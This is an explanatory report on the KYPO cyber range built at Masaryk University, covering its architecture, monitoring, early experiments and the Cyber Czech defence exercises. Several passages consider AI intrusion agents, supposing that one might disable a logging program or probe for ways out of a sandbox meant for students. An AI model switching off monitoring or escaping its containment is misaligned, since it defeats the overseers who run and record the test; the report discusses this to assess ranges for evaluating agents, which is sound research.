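# The KYPO Cyber Range Platform from Masaryk University

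## What a cyber range is and what Masaryk University built

KYPO is a cyber range, a system that builds isolated computer networks on which people can practise breaking into machines and defending them. Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, began developing it in 2013. In 2020 the university released a rebuilt version, the KYPO Cyber Range Platform (KYPO CRP), under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Development under that name has since ended, but according to the project's home page, *KYPO Cyber Range Platform*, the code and documentation remain open and work continues on a compatible successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform.

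Organisations build cyber ranges so that they can rehearse attacks away from networks in daily use, where an attack may take down services that people need and defenders who are still learning make mistakes. By 2013 a survey for the Australian Department of Defence had found more than 30 publicly documented ranges and testbeds worldwide. Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues write in *KYPO Cyber Range* that classified ones probably exist too, and that many owners treat their ranges' technical details as sensitive. KYPO's builders published its design and later its code.

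### The name and the origin

"KYPO" is short for *Kybernetický polygon*, the Czech title of the research project that funded the first version. Masaryk University's *10th anniversary of the KYPO Cyber Range Platform* (2023) explains that *polygon* in Czech means a training ground, usually a military one. English texts translate the title as "Cybernetic Polygon" or "Cybernetic Proving Ground".

The idea for the cyber range came from CSIRT-MU, the university's security incident response team, which started in 2009 as a few IT experts in a small office. Other organisations soon began to call the team for help. It came to see that many of these calls stemmed from a shortage of trained people, and a place to practise seemed a sensible remedy.

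Masaryk University's own accounts differ on whom the team then approached and when. The *MUNI KYPO Story* dates the talks to 2011 and 2012, with the national security office that handled cybersecurity at the time. The anniversary account dates them to 2013, with NÚKIB, the National Cyber and Information Security Agency. NÚKIB was not created until 2017, so the earlier date and the older office are more likely to be correct.

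The Interior Ministry's funding is better documented. *Cybernetic Proving Ground*, the project record kept by the Czech technology agency TA ČR, lists a duration of 1 April 2013 to 30 September 2015 and a cost of 10.456 million Czech crowns, almost all of it public money. The ministry rated the results excellent. Research came first in the stated goals: the team was to carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure in a virtual environment, analyse them and develop new methods of protection. Educating security teams came last. Over the following years, teaching became a much more visible use of KYPO than research.

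For a while, the name also referred to a physical laboratory. In *Masaryk University opens a training place for cyber-attacks*, Fojtů (2015) reported that a "Cyber polygon", both physical and virtual, had opened that May. It cost 22 million crowns, funded by the state's security research programme and a second public programme. The laboratory was at the Faculty of Informatics, in a space that the architects had intended for a helicopter simulator. The rest of this report focuses on the software.

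### Virtual machines, clouds and sandboxes

A virtual machine is a computer created by software. A program on a physical server sets aside a share of the processor, memory and disk, and an operating system starts up there as it would on its own hardware. It starts from a disk image, a snapshot of a computer's disk that people can store and copy as a single file. Ten copies of one image produce ten machines that start out alike.

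A cloud is a pool of computing power that many users share and draw on as they need it. In its definition, NIST, the American standards institute, stresses that users can get resources and give them back quickly, with little effort from the people who run the servers. Companies rent out clouds, but a university can also build one from its own servers. KYPO CRP relies on OpenStack, open-source software for building clouds.

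The cloud is also the expensive part. *CTF as a Service* (2026), which describes a lighter system for hacking competitions, lists KYPO among the platforms that need considerable hardware and specialist staff. This is an outside view, but the developers' own figures do not contradict it. Their home page says a single server with 16 processor cores and 128 GB of memory is enough for a working installation. *Scalable Learning Environments for Teaching Cybersecurity Hands-on* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2021) includes a comparison that lists the required hardware as a "cloud of tens of servers". Both can be true, since the load depends on how many people train at once and how large a network each of them gets.

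Each of them gets a sandbox, which is one virtual machine or a network of them, cut off from the outside world and from other people's sandboxes. An instructor who expects thirty students asks the platform for a pool, a group of sandboxes that it builds from the same description, usually with a few to spare. The description is a set of text files. Masaryk University's *Sandboxes Overview* divides it into two parts, one listing the machines and networks and the other listing the software and settings to install on them.

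### A trainee, a server and a flag

A trainee on the KYPO Cyber Range Platform might have to break into a server on an invented company's network. She opens a website and enters an access token from her instructor, according to *Linear Training Run*, a page of Masaryk University's documentation for the platform. If the session is active and a sandbox is free, the platform assigns that sandbox to her alone. She then has a map of the network, a way to log in to her own machine on it, and a first task.

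Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues give an example of such a task from a game named *Secret Laboratory*. The trainee learns the server's address, 10.1.26.9, and has to find out which vulnerable program is running there. She uses nmap, a standard tool that probes a computer's network ports and lists the programs that respond and, with the right option, their versions. She then types the program's name and version into the website. A correct answer earns 100 points and opens the next task. Three hints are available, with deductions of 10, 15 and 10 points, so a trainee who takes them all can still earn 65. She can also view the full solution, but then she earns no points for that level.

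In a later task she might use a known flaw in that program to get a command line on the server and find a file that only an administrator can open. She then submits the line of text inside it.

That line of text is a flag. The word comes from "capture the flag", a family of hacking competitions, and in KYPO it covers any answer that the website can check against a stored one, including the program name in the first task. This means no instructor has to watch. But a flag proves only that the trainee knows the string, and a classmate may have told her. The organisers of iCTF, a long-running competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, use a program to replace the flags from time to time. KYPO CRP can also log the commands that a trainee types, each with the time, the machine and the directory, and send them to a central store. An instructor can use that log to check whether she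 broke in and reconstruct how.

According to the documentation, a trainee who has finished a training cannot start it again until someone deletes the old attempt, a rule that reflects the classroom setting.

### Emulation and simulation

The server in this example is emulated, which means that its hardware is virtual but it runs a real operating system and the actual vulnerable program. Masaryk University's *Use Cases* likewise describes KYPO CRP as a platform for virtual networks with full operating systems and network devices.

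A simulation computes what would happen from a simplified model. The model might consist of a list of machines, a note that one of them has a weak web server, and a rule that an attack on that server works eight times in ten, with no real server running. A laptop can work through thousands of such moves while a single virtual machine is still starting up, which makes simulation attractive for work that needs many attempts. But a simulated attack succeeds because a rule in the model says it does, whereas in an emulated network the attacker has to exploit a real flaw, possibly in a way the designers never thought of. Ordinary attack tools also work unchanged in an emulated network.

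Some systems mix the two. CyberVAN, a testbed funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, runs real applications on virtual machines and sends their traffic through a simulated network. Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues note that researchers can approximate a large internet provider's network this way, whereas emulating every device would take far too much hardware. Writers in this field use these terms loosely. KYPO's own developers often wrote of "simulating" infrastructure when their machines ran complete operating systems, which is emulation by the definitions here.

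### Training sessions and team exercises

The trainee above works alone. Thirty others may be doing the same training at the same time, but each has a separate sandbox, so nothing one of them breaks affects the rest. In a team exercise, groups with different jobs share one large network. Some attack and others defend, and what one group does changes the situation for another.

*KYPO* (Čeleda, Čegan and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned one-day exercise of this sort, with about 40 people and a sandbox of roughly 110 machines. The teams were named by colour, as is customary in the field. Five Blue teams, with 20 players in all, defended networks that attackers had already compromised. A Red team of security professionals attacked them. The White team wrote the story, set the rules, refereed and sent the Blue teams extra work, such as questions from invented journalists. The Green team ran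 the infrastructure and repaired it when something crashed.

The Red team followed a fixed plan of attack and used only the weaknesses that the organisers had left in the networks, so that every Blue team faced the same load. Otherwise, the scores would have depended partly on which Blue team interested the attackers most. People did much of the scoring. The system automatically measured how long each service stayed up, but Red team members entered the points for their attacks by hand.

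A training session is easier to repeat than an exercise because it needs only a fresh sandbox and a trainee, while each run of an exercise means bringing all the participants together again. Čeleda and colleagues wrote that organisers can repeat a training session many times but that an exercise is a one-off event. This slightly overstates the difference, since the developers had held six runs of a defence exercise for 50 participants by 2017.

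### AI intrusion agents and the need for repetition

An AI intrusion agent could take the trainee's place. This is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of a network break-in by using tools itself. Usually, a language model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it on a computer inside the network and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. In the trainee's exercise, the agent would scan the server, pick out the vulnerable program, try an attack, try another if the first failed, and submit the flag. It is much more like the lone trainee than the 2015 Red team, because nobody has fixed its route in advance.

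A single attempt is weak evidence of how good an agent is. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may scan one port first today and a different one tomorrow, and a small early difference can lead to an entirely different attack. For example, one agent might get into the server in half of its runs and a weaker one in 30 per cent, where a run is one attempt in a freshly built sandbox. If each agent runs once, there is a 35 per cent chance that only the stronger one succeeds, a 15 per cent chance that only the weaker one does, and a 50 per cent chance that they tie. After a hundred runs each, the standard error on the stronger agent's success rate is about five percentage points, and a gap of twenty points becomes easy to detect.

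The runs also have to begin from the same state. An intruder may crash a service, reset a password, lock an account after too many guesses or leave its tools on a disk. A second agent on the changed network would face an easier or harder task, and nobody could tell how much of its result came from its own actions. One solution is to restore the machines to a saved state. The US military's National Cyber Range can do this, which lets its staff repeat a test with one thing changed. The other is to delete the network and rebuild it from the same description, which is how KYPO CRP makes a sandbox for each new student.

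Masaryk University researchers Drašar, Ruman and Sadlek held a competition for autonomous cybersecurity agents, the AICA Challenge I, on a working prototype of a testing platform. They documented the prototype in *Functional sample of a platform for testing of autonomous cybersecurity systems* (2025).

KYPO CRP was designed for people, and in 2021 its developers typically used it to teach 10 to 30 people at a time. Could separate research groups use a range of this kind as shared infrastructure for repeated trials of AI intrusion agents, running different agents against the same networks and comparing the results? That depends largely on how similar two sandboxes built from the same description are, how much time and hardware each one needs, and whether isolation designed for students would contain an agent that looks for ways out.

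## The first platform, built on OpenNebula, 2013 to 2017

Before KYPO, the university's security team tested its attack-detection methods on the live campus network. According to the conference slides for Vykopal and colleagues' 2017 paper, this put real users at risk, and the team could test little besides detection and could not repeat an experiment under the same conditions. Existing cyber ranges did not fit the team's plans, and some admitted only military users. Kouřil, Rebok and colleagues (2014), in *Cloud-based Testbed for Simulation of Cyber Attacks*, add that several testbeds needed dedicated hardware. Emulab, a testbed that many institutions had copied, handled only IPv4, the older form of internet addressing.

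### Eight requirements

The developers and the project's stakeholders sorted their requirements into what the platform must have, should have, could have, and would not have for now. Eight of the "must haves" most influenced the architecture, and the 2015 and 2017 papers list them in nearly the same words.

| Requirement | What the developers wanted | What they chose or built |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Any network, from one machine to several connected networks, with many operating systems | Full virtual machines on a virtual network of KYPO's own |
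| Scalability | Room for more machines, sandboxes and users | A cloud, which can grow by adding servers |
| Isolation against interoperability | Sandboxes cut off from the world and from each other, but able to connect to outside systems | Separate virtual links, and a small device that connects outside hardware |
| Cost-effectiveness | Ordinary hardware and no dedicated data centre | Capacity in an existing scientific cloud |
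| Built-in monitoring | Traffic records, captured packets, machine statistics and logs, both live and afterwards | A measuring point at the virtual switch of each local network |
| Easy access | A platform that beginners and experts can both use | A web portal with remote desktops, and command-line access for experts |
| Service-based access | Access for teams that cannot afford to build a range | A platform that the university runs and others reach over the internet |
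| Open source | Open-source components, and an open licence for the result | OpenNebula, Open vSwitch and the Liferay portal; the university's own release came in 2020 |

Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote many of the requirements with cloud computing already in mind, so the developers did not really choose a cloud because of the list. Ordinary clouds gave users little control over how a network was laid out, so the developers had to build that part themselves to meet the requirements for flexibility and monitoring.

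### OpenNebula and the five components

The first KYPO platform ran on OpenNebula, an open-source program for managing clouds. The 2014 prototype controlled OpenNebula through its command-line tools. In 2017, Vykopal and colleagues wrote that KYPO was running on OpenNebula and that the adaptation to OpenStack, another such program, was still under development. Masaryk University's 2023 anniversary account can give the impression that KYPO has always run on OpenStack, because it mentions only OpenStack as the software beneath the sandboxes and calls the 2015 system "KYPO CRP", the name of the later open-source version. The 2017 paper may have added to the confusion by elsewhere naming both OpenNebula and OpenStack as clouds on which KYPO can run, which describes the intended design.

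KYPO's developers relied on CERIT-SC, a scientific computing centre at the university, to manage OpenNebula and supply the computing capacity. According to CERIT-SC's *Cybernetic providing ground*, the centre's staff also worked on the testbed. The 2014 pilot used several servers, enough for a few local networks with a dozen machines each. The layers above OpenNebula were meant to hide it completely, but Čeleda and colleagues mention that developers sometimes used its graphical interface to adjust individual virtual machines.

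Five components ran on top of the cloud. An administrator began by uploading a scenario through the web portal. *KYPO: A Tool for Collaborative Study of Cyberattacks in Safe Cloud Environment* (Eichler, Ošlejšek and Toth, 2015) describes the scenario as a file in JSON, a structured text format, that listed the machines, the network, and the participants' roles and instructions. The sandbox management component then requested the machines and networks from the infrastructure management driver, which translated each request into OpenNebula's commands.

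Only the driver accessed the cloud directly, so in principle the developers could support a different cloud by writing a new driver, without changing the other components.

Once the sandbox existed, sandbox management recorded its machines, addresses and routes in the sandbox data store and updated the record whenever someone added or deleted a machine. KYPO needed its own record, separate from OpenNebula's, because it laid its own network over the cloud's, and the addresses inside a sandbox differed from the cloud's addresses. The monitoring management component read the store to identify the links and machines it could measure, and the portal also used the store.

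The separation was probably less complete in practice than on the diagram. Kouřil and colleagues state that KYPO needs enough control over the cloud's lowest level of networking. The 2017 slides by Vykopal and colleagues list two common restrictions that caused problems: clouds do not let an ordinary virtual machine act as a router, and they block traffic sent under a false address. A new driver alone would not remove either restriction.

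The portal consisted of portlets, small windows that a scenario's author could arrange on a web page. One showed the network map, another opened a machine's screen in the browser, and others graphed traffic. Four roles governed access. A scenarist wrote the scenario, an organiser allocated sandboxes and invited people, participants saw only the machines that their part in the scenario allowed, and supervisors could open all of them. Ošlejšek, Toth and colleagues report in *Towards a Unified Data Storage and Generic Visualizations in Cyber Ranges* that different participants often needed different features of the same portlet. Liferay's settings could not provide that, so somebody had to change the code.

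### Virtual cables and free addresses

A local network moves data in frames, each marked with the hardware address of the network card that should receive it. This level of networking is called layer 2. IP addresses such as 10.1.26.9 belong to layer 3 and travel inside the frame. Switches can keep several local networks apart on the same physical equipment by adding a number, called a VLAN tag, to every frame. Machines on the same local network usually share a tag, but in the 2014 design each connection between a machine and its switch had its own tag, so it behaved like a separate cable.

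The switch at the other end of those cables was a virtual machine called the LAN Management Node. Each local network in a sandbox had its own node, which ran Debian Linux and the software switch Open vSwitch. When a machine sent a frame to a neighbour, the frame travelled along the sender's virtual cable to the node. Open vSwitch used earlier traffic to identify which cable led to which hardware address, then forwarded the frame to the right machine. The node's Linux routing tables handled traffic for other local networks. In 2014, a separate routing machine had handled that traffic.

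Every cable needed a VLAN tag that nothing else in the infrastructure was using, and a VLAN tag has only 4,094 usable values. The sandbox for the 2015 exercise, with about 110 machines, would have taken at least 110 of them, so fewer than 40 such sandboxes would have used them all. Q-in-Q tunnelling solves this by putting a second tag around the first, which gives almost 17 million combinations.

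This equipment could deliver frames within a local network without reading IP addresses, so the author of a sandbox could choose any addresses, including public ones that belong to somebody else on the real internet. Thirty students could each have a server at 10.1.26.9 without conflict and follow the same instructions. Kouřil and colleagues also promised support for IPv6 and protocols other than IP. The LAN Management Node could slow a connection or drop some of its packets to imitate an ADSL modem or a mobile phone. Eichler, Ošlejšek and Toth wrote that software in a sandbox could hardly detect that its network was not physical, though they reported no test of this.

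Q-in-Q required all the virtual machines on one local network to be on the same physical server, so a local network could not outgrow that server. This requirement also conflicted with the cloud's scheduler, which decides where each machine starts. The 2017 slides discuss VXLAN as an alternative. It wraps each frame in an ordinary internet packet, but the wrapped frames are larger than the usual 1,500 bytes, and the physical network has to support them. After a restart, a machine's network interfaces could also come up in a random order unless its configuration fixed the order, which was a problem for anyone who wanted identical sandboxes.

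Some equipment cannot run as a virtual machine or has to stay where it is. To connect it, the developers made the "KYPO point", a Raspberry Pi (a cheap computer about the size of a bank card) that opened an encrypted tunnel, or VPN, to a sandbox as soon as it started. Equipment attached to the KYPO point then joined the virtual network. Jakubik's bachelor's thesis at the university, *Pokročilé síťové konfigurace v cloudu* (2015), had already produced tools for connecting an external device automatically, and the KYPO point may have grown out of that work. By 2017 the team was connecting KYPO to industrial control systems and LTE mobile networks. Each connection also extended the sandbox to a physical device that someone had to maintain.

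### Monitoring that participants can switch off

Because all traffic on a local network passed through its LAN Management Node, the developers could measure it there. The virtual switch copied every frame to a probe, which either summarised which machines had communicated with each other, and how much, or saved the packets in full. The results travelled over a separate management network. Kouřil and colleagues gave the users' machines no connection to that network, so that an attack spreading through every available interface could not reach it.

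Network traffic shows only part of a break-in. To find out which programs someone ran or which files they changed, the organisers usually needed a monitoring program on the machine itself. A participant with administrator rights could stop that program, misconfigure it or cut its network connection. The 2014 design had called for monitoring that nobody inside a sandbox could detect, but in 2017 Vykopal and colleagues described a choice between two unsatisfactory arrangements.

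If the organisers needed the data for scoring or to track progress, they had to protect the monitoring programs by telling participants to leave certain programs and network settings alone. The paper describes this as breaking the fourth wall, because a defender who is supposed to be rescuing a power company's network learns that parts of it belong to the organisers. If the data were meant for the participants, the monitoring was part of the scenario, and participants were free to break it as they might at work. The organisers could then lose the records they needed for analysis afterwards.

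The answer was to decide case by case, according to who would use the data and how much intrusion the scenario could tolerate. This is sensible in a classroom, where a referee can explain a prohibition and notice when someone ignores it, but it does nothing to stop an intruder who has taken over a machine. An AI intrusion agent might shut down a logging program just to clear processes out of its way.

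The work was slow even with cooperative participants. Ošlejšek and colleagues made storage easier with a database that could hold new kinds of measurements for a new scenario without changes to its table structure. But they found that preparing the monitoring was still very laborious and far from automatic.

### Early experiments

In the first published experiment, Kouřil and colleagues set up a web server and attacked it with slowhttptest, a tool that opens many connections and sends each request in tiny pieces without ever finishing it. The attack aimed for 500 connections and lasted ten minutes. The server stopped responding after 14 seconds and stayed down until the attack ended. In another run, a protective module closed connections whose requests took too long. The server still went down after 14 seconds, but it recovered once the module's 60-second limit had taken effect. They concluded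 that such modules prevent this class of attack, which overstates the result, since the module only shortened the outage. Processor and memory use showed no unusual peaks in either run, so an administrator watching only those figures would have missed the attack.

In March 2013, a large attack flooded Czech websites with traffic. Jirsík, Husák and colleagues (2014) restaged it over nine minutes in *Cloud-based Security Research Testbed*. Two machines began the attack at minute two, others joined at minutes three and four, and it stopped at six minutes and 40 seconds. The team included the victim and the attacking machines but left out most of the network between them. The experiment reproduces the course of the attack but gives little information about its real volume. Other researchers used KYPO to analyse commercial surveillance software.

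The most informative experiment involved real attackers. In *Honeypot Testbed for Network Defence Strategy Evaluation*, Medková, Husák and colleagues (2017) placed five honeypots, machines that exist only to attract attacks, in a KYPO sandbox. The honeypots had weak passwords and names such as "mail" and "db". Once a minute, a program checked the latest login attempts and decided whether the firewall should block an attacker from a particular machine. To test a defence strategy, researchers had to write only the part of the program that made this decision.

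In August 2016, Medková, Husák and Drašar used the set-up to compare two defence strategies, as described in *Network Defence Strategy Evaluation* (2017). One was based on game theory and accounted for the attacker's likely aims. The other chose the action with the lowest penalty at each moment. Both received penalty points for successful break-ins, for every minute that a block made a service unavailable, and for every change to the firewall. The researchers also ran both strategies against recordings of 15,214 earlier attacks.

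Against live attackers, the cost-based strategy did better, averaging 489 penalty points per attack, while the game-theory strategy averaged 803. The ranking was reversed against the recordings, where the game-theory strategy averaged 1,006 and the cost-based strategy 1,110. Neither did better there than no defence at all, which averaged 1,004. The paper's main explanation for the reversal is that a recording cannot react. About a quarter of the live attackers came back within ten days, compared with 11 per cent before the experiment, when nothing blocked attackers. The game-theory strategy lifted its blocks after only five minutes, so persistent attackers kept triggering new ones.

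The two strategies ran one after the other, for about two weeks each, so they faced different attackers. This may explain some of the gap in the live results. The researchers could not repeat a live run with the same attackers, but they could with the recordings.

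## The Cyber Czech national exercises, from 2015

The first Cyber Czech, a national exercise for the people who look after the state's most important computer systems, took place in Brno on 6 and 7 October 2015. Employees of Czech ministries and other public authorities defended the computer network of a fictional power plant. In Masaryk University's press release *Úřady cvičily boj proti kybernetickým útokům* (2015), vice-rector Michal Bulant called the exercise the first stress test of the whole KYPO facility.

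The National Security Authority (NBÚ) organised the exercise with the university's Institute of Computer Science. KYPO staff and experts from NBÚ's National Cyber Security Centre carried out the attacks together. NÚKIB was founded in August 2017, so it can only have joined for later editions.

Shortly before the event, Čeleda and colleagues wrote that the developers wanted to validate their platform. The scenario gave the authorities practice in applying the 2014 Cyber Security Act. Players had to assess the legal and media consequences of an incident while still repairing the machines.

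Cyber Czech took its format from Locked Shields, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. KYPO's developers had taken part in Locked Shields and knew its range, a network of hundreds of machines that teams reached from their own devices over a VPN. Cyber Czech was smaller, and its organisers brought everyone to the KYPO laboratory even though the platform allowed remote access. They hoped this would encourage people from different institutions to keep working together afterwards, and expected it to help them make any necessary changes faster during the day.

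### Five networks and an invented internet

The 2015 sandbox had about 110 machines. Its global network stood in for the internet and held the attackers' computers and shared services such as e-mail and DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. Each of the five Blue teams had its own network, connected to the global one and split into three segments. A "demilitarised zone" held the servers that had to be accessible from outside, and the other two held desktops and internal servers. By 2017 the organisers had added a segment for industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical machinery.

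Each team of four defended at most about 20 machines, since it would have had only 22 even if the global network had contained none. The four sat around one table with three computers, talked to each other directly and e-mailed everyone else. The Red, White and Green teams worked in separate rooms and stayed in touch by conference call.

Each Blue team played an emergency crew that had to recover an organisation's compromised network. The players didn't know the organisation's users, its managers or the newspapers that might call, as its own staff would, so the organisers gave them a background story along with the network map and the passwords. The teams then had several hours to explore and secure the machines before the Red team began its attacks.

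This quiet period probably explains why accounts of the exercise differ on its length. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary et al., 2017) describes a one-day exercise. *Evaluation of Cyber Defense Exercises Using Visual Analytics Process* (Ošlejšek, Vykopal et al., 2018) gives the length of each run as two days. According to a news report on Masaryk University's site, the 2015 players got to know the infrastructure on the Tuesday and faced six hours of attacks on the Wednesday.

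The organisers deliberately kept the quiet period short. Under time pressure, players made mistakes on the machines they were trying to protect. The Green team's monitoring detected many of these mistakes, and the White team could then offer a hint, though it had to guide all teams equally.

### The same attacks for every team

The Red team's plan followed the usual course of a break-in at a critical facility. The attackers scanned the network for active machines and open ports, then broke into the machines that offered public services. From there they gained higher privileges and moved into the internal segments to complete their mission, such as shutting down a control system. In 2015 the day began with simple floods of traffic to overwhelm servers and ended with an attack on the systems of a major industrial company.

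Most of the attacks used public, well-known vulnerabilities that were either recent or widespread. The organisers added tailor-made malware to imitate a more sophisticated opponent. The Red team exploited the planted weaknesses in a fixed order and was not allowed to attack the exercise's own service infrastructure.

This gave every Blue team the same planned load, but each team changed its network during the day, so the same attack could meet quite different defences by the afternoon.

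Those changes also made the attacks hard to automate. Vykopal and colleagues thought that the Red and White teams could benefit from semi-automated routines, since the scenario was rigid. But a routine might look for a file in its default location after a Blue team had moved it, and then a person would have to step in. Vykopal and colleagues also knew of no easily deployable program that imitated ordinary users' network traffic, so members of the White team logged in to the machines and played the users.

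An AI intrusion agent might well find the moved file. It might also find an unplanned route, which would leave the Blue teams with unequal loads. The organisers of Cyber Czech wanted an attacker who could improvise around small obstacles but would not improvise beyond that.

### Points from a monitor and points from people

Only one part of the scoring, the availability of services, was automated. Nagios, a widely used monitoring program, checked the services in each Blue network at regular intervals. When a service went down or came back, a central server logged the change and the scoring system converted it into points. In the 2015 design, a team earned more points the longer its services ran. By 2017, Vykopal and colleagues were describing penalties for unreachable services.

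People scored the rest. The Blue team lost a set number of points when an attack succeeded and a portion of them when it partly succeeded. The Red team entered these penalties by hand because the right amount depended on details that an expert had to review.

The White team scored the tasks it set and judged the quality of the teams' reports. According to slides by Čeleda and colleagues, it also imposed a penalty for ten minutes of direct access to a machine, which represented a walk to the server room.

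Both kinds of points could be misleading. If a Blue team took a service offline for a good reason, the monitor still registered a fault. When an attack failed, the Red team could not always tell whether the defenders had stopped it or the cyber range had broken down, so it had to ask the Green team. To check, the Green team needed its own account on every machine. The rules stated that no attack would come from that account, so the players had no reason to lock it out.

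The White team had to time some of its tasks to the Red team's attacks, but KYPO had no tool for this, so the two teams coordinated outside the platform.

Martina Ulmanová of NBÚ said after the 2015 exercise that the aim had not been to find a winner. The organisers still showed every team's total score on a shared scoreboard throughout the day, because they believed it added stress and a competitive mood. The totals depended heavily on the organisers' priorities, so the same performance could earn a different rank under different weights. Čeleda and colleagues chose to reward availability and resistance to attack, and noted that other organisers might give more weight to confidentiality.

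Cyber Czech held the attack constant and measured the defence, so researchers testing AI intrusion agents would need to do the reverse. The automatic half of the scoring would show which services an agent had knocked out, but it would not detect an agent that copied a database and left every service running.

### Months of work for a day of attacks

Most of the work was preparation, which Vykopal and colleagues say took several months and involved system administrators, penetration testers, incident handlers, managers and lawyers. The organizers had to set the learning objectives, write the story and the attack plan, build a network to match, and then assign points to each service, attack and task.

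The diagram of the exercise process lists teams of 5, 8, 12 and 24 people, 49 in total. The exercise had grown to six Blue teams by then, so the 24 are almost certainly the players, in teams of four. That leaves 25 people to attack, referee and maintain the network, roughly one for each player. The KYPO laboratory had six tables with room for three or four learners each, so a larger exercise would have needed more space as well as more staff.

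The organisers knew little about the players, who came from many employers, whereas a university teacher can look up which courses a student has passed. They sent out questionnaires and used the answers to spread experts evenly across the teams. They recommended asking which tools a person used to detect attacks, because a general question about experience was less useful. But the self-assessments proved inaccurate, and the researchers began to look into replacing them with short quizzes and practical tasks.

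Before any players arrived, the Red and White teams spent a full day testing the attacks and tasks. Volunteers then played the Blue role in a dry run that followed the same timetable as the real event. The dry run took a lot of staff time, but Vykopal and colleagues considered it essential for a new exercise. It tested the story and whether the exercise could be set up repeatedly.

However, the dry run was a poor guide to scoring. If the volunteers were more skilled than the real players, or their teams were a different size, an attack that seemed too easy to stop might have been about right. Organisers who adjusted the points after the dry run could make the scoring worse.

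The specification of systems, network settings and vulnerabilities changed constantly during preparation, so a wiki page or readme file describing it soon went out of date. Vykopal and colleagues advised writing the specification as text files for an automation tool such as Ansible. The tool configures the machines from these files, so the files have to be correct.

### Feedback that arrived weeks later

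During the exercise, the players got little feedback beyond the scoreboard. A team could see its score drop without knowing which attack had succeeded or what it should have done. This was partly intentional, since real attackers do not explain their attacks either. But the players also had to wait days or weeks for a proper explanation, which *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) attributes to the labour of analysing their actions.

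Right after the attacks ended, the Red, White and Green teams gave a very short assessment. The only full, authoritative account came at a half-day workshop some weeks later, where the Red team went through its attacks and described how to prevent them. Vykopal and colleagues found that players were still learning at the workshop, especially novices and those who had found the exercise difficult.

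The team later built a tool that players could use as soon as the exercise ended. It plotted their team's score over time, marked each change with a short reason, and asked the players to comment on what they had done.

In the surveys that Ošlejšek and colleagues analysed, most players said that they had gained new skills or reshaped old ones. Some said that they had learned nothing new, and others admitted that they lacked the skills to take part properly. This is modest evidence of learning, because it rests largely on the players' own accounts, with no practical test before and after. The researchers called their conclusions provisional, given the small number of teams.

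Nearly all the players also said they had felt involved. The organisers could not check this because most of their data covered whole teams, so one person on a team of four might have done most of the work without the records showing it.

The findings on the infrastructure matter more for comparing runs. Many players reported technical problems. The Green team knew about many of them but had missed several, and the organisers had no statistics on how stable or responsive the sandbox had been. A referee can usually work around such problems in a classroom, but in a comparison of AI agents, an unnoticed fault could be counted as a failed attack and the run would not be repeated.

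### How much of the exercise came back

Vykopal and colleagues counted six runs of the exercise between 2015 and 2017, with about 120 learners in total. In their other 2017 paper, on the platform's design, they mention six runs for 50 participants. The figures are consistent if the 50 is per run and includes the organisers, since 120 learners over six runs averages 20 per run. Ošlejšek and colleagues put the total at eight runs by the end of 2017.

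To repeat the exercise, the organisers recreated the sandbox, ran the existing scenario for a new group and held another evaluation. They could keep the network, story, attack plan and scoring rules, and correct whatever had gone wrong the last time. After one or two repeats they could also skip the dry run. Vykopal and colleagues wrote that a repeat took much less effort and far fewer people than the first run, but they gave no figures.

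Some of the work had to be repeated for every exercise. The Red team attacked by hand, the White team answered e-mails in character, and someone had to prepare the workshop. A university can create another copy of 110 machines in the cloud far more easily than it can find another 25 qualified people for two days.

The eight runs also differed from one another. Between the 2015 design and the 2017 paper, the exercise gained a sixth Blue team and an industrial segment, and its story moved from a power plant to a railway. Masaryk University reported that the organisers had revised the exercise after its first year to make it more realistic. These changes made sense for training, but they mean that scores from 2015 and 2017 are not directly comparable.

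### What the exercises recorded

During each run, KYPO could store the network traffic, and every machine sent its system messages to a central log server. The auditing tools could capture logins, restarts, e-mail deliveries and the commands that players typed. The scoring system recorded every penalty, and the organisers collected questionnaires and their own notes.

This combination is unusual in security research. A company that records its network traffic seldom knows for certain which parts belong to an attack. In Cyber Czech, the Red team followed a schedule and entered its results during the exercise, so researchers could match much of the malicious traffic to known actions and use the data to test intrusion detection software. The match would be imperfect, because human attackers enter results late or forget a step. Another limitation is that the background traffic came from a few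 people pretending to be office workers.

In practice, the organisers used the records mainly for scoring, troubleshooting and the workshops. Ošlejšek and colleagues admit that they usually exported the data by hand and processed it in outside tools, and that some useful data was never recorded. They deleted the dry-run data before the real exercise began because the volunteers behaved differently from the intended players.

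### Later editions and an incomplete record

The early editions are fairly easy to reconstruct from the university's news pages and papers. After 2017 the details become sparse.

| When | Scenario | Defenders | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 October 2015 | Power plant | Five teams from ministries and other authorities | KYPO |
| 18–19 October 2016 | Railway network, including a nuclear waste transport | Experts who protect critical information systems | KYPO |
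| Third run of Cyber Czech 2016 | Unclear | Guests from several countries in southern Europe | KYPO |
| Runs in 2017 | Unclear | About 20 learners per run | KYPO |
| 2018 and 2019 | Unclear | Czech and foreign teams | Probably KYPO |
| 2020 onwards | Unclear | Unclear | KYPO CRP for at least one edition, of uncertain date |

Masaryk University's *Experti cvičili obranu železniční sítě před hackery* (2016) describes the scenario of the 2016 edition, in which disputes over the migration crisis had turned violent and the players had to protect the system that managed the trains. The university's *Third round of cyber exercise Cyber Czech is taking place* (2016) reports on the run for southern European guests.

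Foreign teams regularly took part. Masaryk University (2019) reported that the exercise had been held regularly since 2015 and that Brno had hosted people from Estonia, Israel, Croatia, South Korea, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, Kosovo, Serbia and Macedonia. Many countries had no comparable technology, so their experts had to travel to practise.

In an undated post for CONCORDIA, an EU research project that ended in March 2023, Jakub Čegan of Masaryk University describes a visit by the project's partners to a Cyber Czech exercise on the KYPO Cyber Range Platform. He still describes a two-day event with dozens of machines, which the platform deployed automatically. He also asks whether such exercises use too many resources and suggests automated attackers as one remedy, an idea the organisers had already raised in 2017.

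On an undated page about exercise types, NÚKIB states that "until now" it had developed Cyber Czech with Masaryk University and run it on a modified version of KYPO. The page links to material from 2019, so it dates from that year or later. The phrase "until now" may reflect a planned change of partner or range, or just a careless translation.

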